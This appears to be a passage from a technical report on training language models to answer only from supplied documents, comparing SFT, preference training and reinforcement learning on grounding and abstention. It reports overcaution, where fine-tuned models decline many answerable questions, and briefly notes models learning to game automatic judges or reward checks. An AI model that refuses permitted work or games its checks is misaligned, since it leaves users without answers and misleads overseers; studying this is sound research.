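When unanswerable questions make up 50% of the training set, their training odds are 1 to 1. The real odds are 1 to 9, so the model overestimates the odds by a factor of nine. If a question has a 12% chance of having no answer, the model estimates the chance at 55% and declines. Answering would have been better, since its expected harm is $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$, against 0.88 from declining.

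The formula assumes that the model judges answerability as well as its training allows, that it gives the reply to which it assigns the highest probability, and that the training questions otherwise resemble real ones. None of these assumptions will hold exactly, so the formula is a starting point. The team should train on two or three shares and compare the rates of both over-abstention and ungrounded answers.

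### Four training items

These four items cover the main types. Each row contains everything that goes into the chat template.

| Instruction | Context | Question | Target reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the policy below. If it does not settle the question, say so. | Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026. 1. Full-time staff receive 31 days of paid annual leave in the calendar year. 2. The site nurse approves requests for leave. | Who approves my request? | The site nurse. |
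| Use nothing but the attached documents, and follow the one for the year in question. | Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2023. Full-time staff receive 21 days of paid annual leave. Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026. Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid annual leave. | How much paid leave do full-time staff get in 2026? | The 2026 policy states: "Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid annual leave." So the answer is 23 days. |
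| Keep to what the leave policy states, and tell the employee if it leaves her question open. | Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026. 1. Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid annual leave in the calendar year. 2. The payroll office approves requests for leave. | Are public holidays on top of the 23 days? | The policy doesn't say. It gives full-time staff 23 days of paid annual leave and has no rule on public holidays. |
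| Help the employee as fully as you can, using the leave policy and what you know of other employers. | Tilbury Pumps staff leave policy, 2026. 1. Full-time staff receive 23 days of paid annual leave in the calendar year. 2. The payroll office approves requests for leave. | Are public holidays on top of the 23 days? | The policy doesn't say. At many employers they are, but check with the payroll office before you book. |

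The first item is a counterfactual that changes both the allowance and the person who approves requests. The second has a near-miss passage, and its target quotes the right document, as RAFT's targets do. The last two are a matched pair, with the same document and question but different instructions. Their targets begin with the same sentence and then diverge, which teaches the model to follow the instruction throughout its reply.

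The grounding instruction is worded differently in each of the first three items. A full set needs dozens of wordings, including some that name the source differently or put the instruction after the document. It also needs pairs like the last two items, but with answerable questions. If the permissive instruction appeared only with unanswerable questions, the model could learn to treat it as a sign of a missing rule.

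### Writing and checking the targets

Whoever writes the targets should use only the document. A personnel officer who knows that Tilbury lets staff carry over five days may include this in a target without noticing that the policy doesn't mention it. A language model with a strict grounding instruction can write targets more cheaply, but it makes the same kind of mistake, so its drafts need checking too.

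#### Why an unsupported target teaches the wrong habit

Suppose that 5% of the targets about the annual allowance end with "plus public holidays", and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them from the rest. If the model gives the addition a probability $p$, its average loss at that point is

$$-0.05\log p - 0.95\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.05$. A model trained to perfection on this set would therefore add public holidays 5% of the time when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. More items with the same share of errors wouldn't help.

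Since the policy contains nothing about public holidays, the model can make those words more likely only by relying on its parametric knowledge or guessing. This can also encourage it to add plausible details to answers about other documents, such as contracts and patient records.

#### Facts that are new to the model

Some older evidence suggests that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions without documents and varied the share whose answers were new to the model. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what they knew, but their tendency to state false facts rose linearly as they learned the new ones. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which training a model on facts it probably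 knew improved its accuracy.

Later findings help explain the effect. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to answer unfamiliar training items. A model trained to answer those items confidently does the same with new questions, so the training set includes unanswerable items with abstentions as targets, which should teach the model to abstain. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer, even in unrelated contexts.

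Most of this research used questions without documents, so it is no reason to avoid documents full of new facts. A training example can rely on a new fact if the prompt contains it. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by training models on altered facts, with and without the passages that stated them. The models trained with passages memorised fewer of the false facts, kept more of their original knowledge, and were better at using a passage when tested.

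#### Removing the unsupported claims

To clean the targets, the team can split each one into claims, have a judge check every claim against the document, and cut or rewrite those that fail. Suppose that 10% of the drafts contain an unsupported claim, and the judge flags 80% of these and 10% of the good ones. If the team discards every flagged draft, the share of bad ones among the rest is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = 2.4\%,$$

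at the cost of 17% of the drafts. A false alarm here wastes one draft, whereas a miss teaches a bad habit, so it makes sense to use a stricter judge than for measurement. The danger is that a strict judge may reject valid inferences as well. The remaining targets would then mostly be quotations, and the model might start to decline questions such as whether an employee in her second month can take a paid day off. A person should therefore read a sample of the discarded drafts.

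### Training on marked bad replies

A bad reply can be useful in training if the item marks it as bad. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, produced such replies by interfering with the model's retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the context. When they turned off the 100 strongest in Llama-2-7B-Chat, its average groundedness score fell from 80.1 to 35.9. Turning off 100 other heads at random lowered it only to 77.1. The errors also resembled the model's natural ones, since the most common type in both cases was a partly supported reply with an invented remainder, like "23 days a year, plus public holidays".

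The researchers then took 5,677 questions with documents. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote a good reply to each, and the model to be trained, with its retrieval heads turned off, wrote a bad one. During training, one special token marked the good replies and another marked the bad ones. The documents and questions were the same for both, so the model had to learn which token went with grounded text and which with ungrounded text. When the trained model is used, the system supplies the token for good replies.

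The full method, called RHIO, also uses the other token when the model writes. At each step the model scores every possible next token under both marks. If $z^+$ is a token's score under the good mark and $z^-$ its score under the bad one, the system uses

$$(1+\alpha)\,z^+ - \alpha\,z^-$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. Suppose the reply so far is "23 days a year". Under the good mark a full stop scores 2 and a comma 1, and under the bad mark they score 1 and 4. The combined scores are 2.2 and 0.4. If these were the only two options, the chance of a comma, and with it of an unsupported addition, would fall from 27% to 14%.

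#### Results on GroundBench

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GroundBench, which they assembled from five existing datasets. It has 2,913 questions that call for long answers, all with documents that contain enough information. An automatic checker judged whether the documents supported each sentence. These are the average scores:

| Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompting | 82.3 |
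| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Prompting | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompting | 52.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain SFT on the good replies | 73.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | SFT on marked good and bad replies | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Full RHIO | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Plain SFT on the good replies | 74.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | SFT on marked good and bad replies | 80.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Full RHIO | 83.8 |

For the 7B model, most of the gain over plain SFT came from the marked replies. The comparison between SFT and prompting is less direct because it involves different models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also matched the reference answers unusually badly, so weak grounding may not be the only reason for its low score. On one of the five datasets, which allows a closer comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 80.1 without further training, plain SFT scored 82.5, and RHIO scored 90.3. If the prompts were the same, plain SFT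 added little to a model that already followed instructions.

The scores for plain SFT are also close to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which generated the targets. A model trained on another model's replies will probably pick up the unsupported claims in them, and Huang and colleagues describe no step that removed such claims. Careful cleaning of the targets might have raised the plain SFT score and narrowed RHIO's lead.

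Some of RHIO's gain may come from replies that cover less. On one dataset, the 7B model's replies covered 42.1% of the points in the reference answers with RHIO, compared with 47.9% after plain SFT. But two people who rated 50 replies from each system found the 13B model's replies more complete with RHIO (3.8 out of 5) than with plain SFT (3.2), although GPT-4o's were the most complete (4.2). They judged 87.5% of the 13B model's statements fully supported with RHIO, against 76.8% with plain SFT and 86.5% for GPT-4o.

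The gains depended on how the researchers made the bad replies. Swapping names or relationships in good replies gave only marginal gains, and asking a model to write an ungrounded reply worked less well than turning off its retrieval heads. Bad replies from the model being trained also helped more than those from another model. A team that can't modify attention heads could therefore collect and mark the ungrounded replies its own model produces.

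### How many items to use

The RHIO models were trained on 5,677 questions with two replies each. CINGS used 29,000 items, and its average score was still rising roughly linearly at that size. The two studies measured different things, so neither establishes a minimum number of training items. The CINGS scores depended mainly on finding the right answer, and stopping a model from inventing carry-over rules could take far fewer items.

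When the budget is limited, adding documents probably helps more than adding questions about each one. A model trained on a thousand questions about a single policy could memorise that policy's rules and would get little practice at reading unfamiliar ones.

### Testing new wordings and new domains

A model may learn the training template instead of the instruction's meaning. Huang and colleagues used the same prompt in training and testing, with an instruction to answer "using only the provided retrieval documents". CINGS also supplied documents in the same form in training and testing. Their results therefore apply to those templates. If somebody at Tilbury rewords the instruction or moves the policy to another part of the prompt, the assistant may behave differently.

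A test of three prompts can separate the possibilities. It needs questions on which an unrestricted model would add outside knowledge:

| Prompt in the test | Model learned the instruction's meaning | Model learned one phrase | Model learned a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction as worded in training | Few ungrounded claims | Few | Few |
| A new wording | Few | Many | Few |
| No grounding instruction | Many | Many | Few |

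Real models will fall somewhere in between, so the size of the change from one row to the next matters more than the label. The new wordings should come from people who haven't read the training set, such as the managers who will write prompts for the assistant.

The same reasoning applies to documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trained several methods on part of ConFiQA, a dataset of altered facts, and tested them on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three earlier methods raised the share of exactly correct answers on ConFiQA's single-step questions from 49.0% to between 73.2% and 77.7%. On questions from SQuAD, which also included conflicts but were not used in training, the share went from 46.0% to between 45.8% and 49.7%. Most of these methods go beyond plain SFT, but a test set that resembles the training set would overstate the gains from SFT in the same way.

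The team should separate the training and test domains before it makes any altered copies, or edited versions of the test documents will end up in training. Leave policies from other companies are a weak test for a model trained on Tilbury's, because the rules and the questions are so similar. Contracts or patient records are a better test. If the error rate falls on leave policies but not on those, the training has worked only for leave policies. That may be enough for Tilbury Pumps until the assistant also has to answer from other documents, such as the pension rules.

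## What fine-tuning for grounding costs, and the alternatives to it

Fine-tuning a model to keep to its documents changes weights that it also uses for everything else. There is good evidence that this can make the model worse at requests unrelated to documents and can lead it to decline questions that its documents answer.

### Worse replies to other requests

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the first side effect on Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations. They tuned it further on tasks that depend on a supplied text: short answers copied from passages, full-sentence answers, and summaries. Every training prompt included an instruction to add no new information, and the training set contained no ordinary requests.

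After this training, GPT-4's average rating of Vicuna's replies to open-ended requests fell from 0.79 to 0.49, a drop of 37.9%. An automatic score for how well the supplied text supported the model's summaries and full-sentence answers rose from 0.43 to 0.82. For answers meant to be copied from the passages, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.92, but it only checked whether the reply appeared there word for word, so Vicuna's original replies could fail just because they were full sentences.

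Shorter replies could explain the lower ratings. The copied answers in the training set averaged 6 tokens, while replies in the ordinary instruction data averaged 305. To test this, the researchers looked separately at requests where the reply's length had barely changed. Ratings fell by 22.0% on those requests, against 36.8% in the whole sample, so length seems to explain perhaps two fifths of the loss. This estimate is rough because requests whose replies stayed about the same length probably call for short replies anyway.

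In the reverse experiment, the researchers tuned LLaMA-7B first on the document tasks and then on ordinary requests. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its support score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Short and long replies both got worse, but the long ones worsened more. This fits the finding by Goyal and colleagues that general instruction tuning can weaken reliance on the context. Here too, the prompt always included the instruction to add nothing new.

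#### Mixing the two kinds of training

The simplest remedy is to train on both kinds of item together. The researchers also tried a second stage, called RESET. The mixed model wrote several replies to each training prompt with different sampling settings, automatic judges scored them, and the researchers continued the fine-tuning on the best reply to each prompt. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

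| Further training | Support score, summaries and full-sentence answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks mixed with ordinary requests | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The mix, then RESET on 2,000 selected replies | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Mixing alone recovered 26 of the 30 points that Vicuna had lost, with almost no loss of support. The extra gain from RESET is less certain, because the researchers used the same automatic measure of support to choose the training replies and to score the final model. They acknowledge that the model could have learned to score well with the judges, although the gains also appeared on datasets left out of training.

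Later experiments tested for other losses. Models trained with CINGS, which always had a passage during training, often did worse than ordinarily tuned models when tested without a document. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained four models to follow false documents, then tested them without documents on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy changed by about a point on average. This suggests that the training did little harm to the models' factual knowledge, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well they still handle writing tasks such as drafting an email.

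The Vicuna result comes from one small model from 2023, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with a current model. With little effort, a team can include ordinary requests in the training set and compare the model's replies to held-out ordinary requests before and after fine-tuning. Tilbury Pumps can skip both steps if it uses the model only for leave questions.

### Declining questions that the text answers

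*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured the second side effect as part of a larger test of when models decline to answer. The test used the wiki of the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding items. The models could search only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions came from those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones came from pages created later.

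One unanswerable question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old wiki covers leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper, which arrived in July 2025. Each question also begins with a short scenario written from the old pages, in this case about jumping a fence on a horse. As a result, the search tends to return passages on familiar topics that don't contain the answer. Removing the scenarios from a test of ten models raised the average rate of correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%.

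A language model wrote the questions, another checked them against the old wiki, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand. Their prompt let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages, and told them to decline if neither contained the answer.

The scoring separates an abstention from a premise denial, which is a reply that the thing in the question doesn't exist. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and so gives no points. This counts as a failure because an old wiki can't establish that the item doesn't exist. The same mistake at Tilbury would be to tell an employee that the company offers no leave for volunteering, when the policy just doesn't mention it. A language model labelled the replies, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70.

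#### What training to abstain did

The researchers tested 27 general models in 40 configurations, because 13 of the models ran both with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. They also tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain. Two were different sizes of Trust-Align, which were trained on pairs of better and worse replies to answer only from retrieved documents. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to abstain and name what is missing. All three started from Qwen2.5 models, so they can be compared before and after fine-tuning. The table gives percentages for tests with five retrieved passages per question.

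| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7 | 75.9 | Not given |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |

(The published accuracies imply the two approximate attempt rates.)

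Trust-Align made both models decline more than half of the questions they should have answered. On the 395 answerable questions that the 3B model declined, its base model had scored 43.2%. The base model's score on the rest, calculated from the other figures, was about 57%. So the 3B model tended to decline the harder questions after Trust-Align, but it also declined many that it could have got right.

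Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting without improving it. They compared each trained model's correct-abstention rate with the highest rate among general models that attempted at least as many answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning matched Abstain-R1's correct-abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted more of the answerable questions (78.7%). Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, a far more useful combination than Trust-Align's.

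That comparison is with other models, many of them much larger. The training looks better when each model is compared with its own starting point. If Qwen2.5 3B had withheld replies at random until its attempt rate fell to 43.6%, its correct-abstention rate would have risen to about 71%. With Trust-Align it reached 89.3%, so it had learned something about which questions to decline. With the same prompt, Abstain-R1's training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3. The training seems to have made small models better at judging when to decline, but only about as good as some general models already were.

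#### When the trade is worth making

Whether Trust-Align is worthwhile depends on how good the model was before training. If 10% of real questions are unanswerable, the figures above imply that, for every 1,000 questions, training the 3B model prevents about 300 wrong or unsupported answers and loses about 240 right ones. Training the 7B model prevents about 210 and loses about 300. Training the 3B model is therefore worthwhile if a wrong or unsupported answer is at least 0.8 times as harmful as a needless refusal. For the 7B model, it must be at least 1.4 times as harmful.

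Fine-tuning for grounding hurts the larger model more because more of the answers it withholds would have been right. A current model that answers most questions correctly could lose even more, so a recipe developed on a weak model may not be worth using on a strong one.

#### The objection about parametric knowledge

Trust-Align was trained to decline whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer, even if it could answer from parametric knowledge. This benchmark accepts such answers and counts the refusals as mistakes. Thakur and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and say their comparison measures how the methods transfer to a different setting. Abstain-R1 was also tested outside its training setting, which had no retrieved passages.

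Missing passages may explain some of the refusals, but probably not most of them. For 91% of the answerable questions, the search returned the passage the question was written from. Trust-Align 3B declined 56% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can directly account for only about 9 of those 56 percentage points. Some of the other refusals may have occurred because the answer required an inference that the passage didn't spell out, or because the prompt differed from the one used in training. For the leave assistant, refusals for either of those reasons would still be failures.

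A second experiment prompted general models to answer only from the supplied text, instead of training them to do so. The researchers took the prompt from RefusalBench and gave six open models one passage for each of 542 questions. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the ordinary prompt.

Many of those refusals were correct under the stricter rule, since the single passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have declined about half of them. Still, a prompt alone brought correct abstention to Trust-Align's level or higher. Because prompts can also cause over-abstention, a fair test of any training method needs the base model with a strict prompt as a baseline. Similarly, Qwen2.5 3B reached 75.7% with Abstain-R1's prompt,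 which accounted for three quarters of the apparent gain from Abstain-R1.

#### More searching and larger models

The general models correctly abstained much more often when given retrieved passages, with the average rate rising from 17.1% without passages to 56.4% with five. But when the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, the rate fell to 46.4%. The fall was statistically reliable in 30 of the 40 configurations, and no configuration reliably improved. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

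One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the old wiki doesn't mention. After one search, the open model GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer. After more searching, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and listed three sizes. A leave assistant that keeps searching for a carry-over rule could similarly answer from a rule about something else.

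The amount of text may be part of the cause. In 11 of the models, giving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. Repeated searching lowered it further, to 44.9%, but the queries also changed and the model was asked whether its context was sufficient, so the experiment can't separate these causes. A team that adds a search step should measure abstention again, even if accuracy has improved.

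A larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Among the 20 open models, larger ones answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60 with total parameters), but size had no reliable association with correct abstention (−0.24). With only 20 models, the test could have missed a moderate association. Newer models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They would look better if premise denials counted as correct abstentions, because the newer families deny premises more often.

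### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

SFT trains a model on good replies without labeling any reply as bad. Training on the target token also pushes down the alternatives, but how strongly it pushes down each one depends only on the probability the model assigned it, not on how harmful it is.

Suppose the target reply ends after "23 days a year". The model gives a probability of 0.6 to the full stop, 0.2 to "of", which leads to "of paid leave", and 0.2 to a comma, which leads to "plus public holidays". The slope of the SFT loss is 0.2 for both alternatives, so a training step pushes them down equally. The training example doesn't distinguish the harmless "of paid leave" from the addition about public holidays, which is the mistake the training is supposed to prevent.

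SFT also gives the model no practice with replies that start wrongly, such as those that answer "Yes" to the carry-over question. Training can include such replies if they are marked as bad, as Huang and colleagues did with bad replies, but preference training is a more common way to include them.

### Training on a better and a worse reply

In preference training, each item has a prompt and two replies, and the model learns to make one more likely relative to the other. Context-DPO and SCOPE, the method for which Duong and colleagues mixed two models to produce unfaithful text, both use a form called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss for one item is

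$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its context, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy.

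At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good reply by 1 and lowers that of the bad reply by 4, the bracket is 5 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47.

DPO controls only the gap between the log-probabilities of the good and bad replies, so the loss can improve while the good reply becomes less likely. If the good reply's log-probability falls by 2 and the bad reply's falls by 7, the loss is the same as if the good reply's had risen by 5 and the bad reply's had not changed, but the good reply is about seven times less likely than before. The choice of bad replies therefore matters a great deal.

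#### SCOPE and added details

SCOPE needs only documents paired with good target texts. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of the data in the ordinary way. For each item in the other half, they generated a bad reply by mixing in tokens that the original model produced without the document. They then used DPO to train the fine-tuned model to prefer the real target.

Training worked best when 40% to 60% of the tokens in the bad replies came from the model without the document. With a low share, the bad replies were so close to the good ones that training made both less likely, and the model began to repeat itself. With a high share, the bad replies were so obviously wrong that the model learned almost nothing from rejecting them.

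The researchers compared SCOPE with SFT on the full dataset. The table gives two scores for Llama-2-7B's summaries. The first is an automatic score for how well the source supports the summary, and the second measures overlap with a human-written summary. For each score, the SFT result comes first, then the SCOPE result.

| Texts to summarise | Support | Overlap with human summary |
|---|---|---|
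| Medical articles (PubMed) | 46.9 → 58.2 | 24.6 → 24.0 |
| News articles (XSum) | 56.3 → 65.1 | 34.9 → 27.6 |
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 80.7 → 83.7 | 45.2 → 42.2 |

Support also rose on most of the table-description tasks, although it fell from 93.4 to 91.6 on restaurant descriptions for Llama-2-13B. Five people compared 125 pairs of descriptions and found SCOPE's more faithful to the table in 40.0% of cases, SFT's in 15.2%, and no difference in the rest. This comparison is better evidence than the automatic scores, which the researchers had used to tune the method.

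The lower overlap with human summaries is harder to interpret. Duong and colleagues suggest that overlap falls because SCOPE departs from the patterns SFT teaches and avoids irrelevant text, and they note that overlap scores have known weaknesses. But a summary could also lose overlap by leaving out something useful. A team that tries the method should check for omissions as well as unsupported additions.

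#### Context-DPO and knowledge conflicts

Context-DPO targets a different error, in which the model gives its own answer instead of the document's. Bi and colleagues started with true facts, had GPT-4 write short passages about them, and swapped names to make the passages false. Their test set, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions, a third of which require one fact and the rest a chain of two to four. It also supplied the training pairs, in which the preferred reply is reasoned from the false passage and the rejected reply from the true facts.

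The study compared DPO with SFT on the preferred replies alone, and with a prompt that combined an opinion-based framing with an instruction. The table gives the percentage of single-fact questions on which each model adopted the passage's answer.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
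| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The pattern also held on altered passages for questions from another dataset, Natural Questions. Context-DPO reached 88.9% to 98.4%, the prompt 77.8% to 87.4%, and SFT 51.5% to 61.8%.

The prompt beat SFT on three of the four models in the table, even though it needs no training. The researchers conclude that SFT can't teach a model to generalise this behaviour and that DPO can. But the gains from SFT are so small that the SFT run may have barely changed the models. Minder and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning on a similar choice between context and memory. DPO's gain over the untrained models is convincing, but its lead over well-tuned SFT is probably smaller than the lead in the table.

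The training pairs also teach only part of what a grounded assistant needs. Every passage contains an answer, so the model never learns to decline when one is missing. The preferred answer in every pair is the document's false one, so a model could learn to avoid the answer it would give from memory instead of learning to use the passage. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively on ordinary retrieved documents, most of which agree with what the model learned in pretraining.

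#### Pairs that preserve control

If the grounded reply is always the preferred one, preference training can create the same fixed habit as SFT without contrasting items. The solution is to let the preference reverse when the instruction changes:

| Instruction | Preferred reply on public holidays | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the policy | The policy doesn't say. | The policy doesn't say. At many employers they are on top. |
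| Use the policy and your general knowledge | The policy doesn't say. At many employers they are on top. | The policy doesn't say. |

Neither SCOPE nor Context-DPO trained on reversed pairs of this kind, so their results don't show how well such pairs work with DPO.

### Rewarding replies that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs no target replies. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common form of the update is

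$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for reply $y_i$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt. Replies with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. Because the model wrote the replies itself, training covers the mistakes it actually makes, including those that follow from a bad start such as "Yes".

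The reward has to make abstention worthwhile. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$, the best threshold for answering is $w/(1+w)$, the same threshold that applies when wording an instruction about declining. Setting $w$ to 3 teaches the model to answer when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

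Suppose $w = 3$ for the carry-over question, and three of the model's four replies invent a rule while one declines. The rewards are −3, −3, −3 and 0, with an average of −2.25. The update pushes each invented rule down with a weight of 0.75 and the abstention up with a weight of 2.25. But if all four replies invent a rule, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Some SFT on abstentions beforehand can prevent this by getting the model to decline at least occasionally.

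Abstain-R1, an example of this kind of training, gained 12 points over the same model with the same prompt, which is good evidence that the method can improve abstention with little reduction in attempts to answer. The comparison doesn't include a version of the model trained with SFT on the same questions, so we can't tell what reinforcement learning adds to SFT. Abstain-R1 was also trained on questions without documents, and training with documents might well produce a larger gain.

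Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever passes the reward check, so errors in the check end up in the model. A program can easily confirm that a reply names the payroll office, but it would give the same reward to "The payroll office, once your line manager has agreed", so training would do nothing to discourage the unsupported condition. A language model can judge longer replies claim by claim, but even the strongest judges in FACTS Grounding passed about a third of the ungrounded replies. InstructGPT is a reason for caution, because its reward came from people's preferences and its rate of made-up information more than doubled during reinforcement learning.

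### Choosing between the four methods

It makes sense to start with the prompt, because it is quick to change and its results provide a baseline for every other method. If a well-tuned prompt still leaves too many ungrounded claims, SFT with contrasting items is the simplest training to set up. Preference training is a better fit when the remaining errors follow a recognisable pattern, such as added details, because the assistant's own bad replies can serve as the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning is most promising when a program can check the answers reliably, as with names, numbers and abstentions.

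| Method | Data needed | Control by the instruction | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Test questions, but no training data | Takes effect at once and is easy to reverse, but varies with the model and the wording | Needless refusals, sometimes on more than half of the answerable questions |
| SFT | Prompts with grounded target replies | Good if the set includes the same questions under different instructions, otherwise a fixed habit | Worse replies to other requests unless the set includes some, and any unsupported claims in the targets |
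| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse reply, the worse one often generated automatically | Untested in SCOPE and Context-DPO, and probably needs preferences that reverse with the instruction | Trust-Align attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, and SCOPE's summaries overlapped less with human ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a reliable automatic check, but no target replies | Depends on whether the reward changes with the instruction | A small fall in attempts for Abstain-R1, and a risk of learning to exploit errors in the check |

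## Where control by prompt stops

A grounding instruction only shifts the probabilities of the tokens the model could write next, so it can make ungrounded claims rarer but can't rule them out. Suppose an instruction divides the odds of an invented rule by 20. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.05% on a question the model usually handles well, but only from 80% to 17% on one where it usually invents a rule. An employee can't tell from a single answer which kind of question she has asked.

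Testing can't prove that an assistant will never give an ungrounded answer either. An assistant with an error rate of nearly 1% would still get a perfect result on 300 independent questions about 5% of the time, so a perfect result doesn't rule out that rate. At that rate, it would give about ten ungrounded answers a month if it answered 1,000 questions.

A program outside the model can guarantee some things about a reply because it can forbid specific tokens. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used such a program to force every reply into a fixed format with a field for "answer" or "abstain". Groundedness is harder to enforce because it depends on what a claim means, so a person or a program has to judge it and can be wrong.

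### When the text has an answer but the answer is wrong

An instruction to decline when the text doesn't settle the question works only if the model can tell whether it does. Setiawan tested this with 500 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Natural Questions mostly asks for single facts, while HotpotQA questions require facts from two articles. Each question came with five passages in several versions:

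- Supportive: all five were passages with the evidence for the answer, repeated where necessary.
- Degraded: three were such passages and two were related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five were related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: a program swapped the answer in one good passage for a wrong one and added four passages without the answer.

In one misleading passage, for example, the program replaced the name of the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. It could make a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

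Setiawan compared five methods on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. The first was a basic prompt with an instruction to use only the context. The second added a rule to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, and the third also included an instruction to first reason about whether the context was sufficient.

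The last two methods used the second prompt and then checked the answer against the model's memory. The first had the model answer the question again without passages and abstained if the two answers differed. The second had a separate model look for passages that contradicted the answer from memory. Both checks applied only when the model gave an answer from memory and stated a confidence of at least 50%.

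The table shows percentages averaged across the three models and two datasets. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly with the abstention rule and supportive text, so the figure for that rule is zero by definition.

| Method | Answered, text missing | Answered, text misleading | Answered, text supportive | Right answers lost, text supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
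| Abstention rule | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Rule with reasoning | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Comparison with memory | 0.1 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Search for contradictions | 0.2 | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

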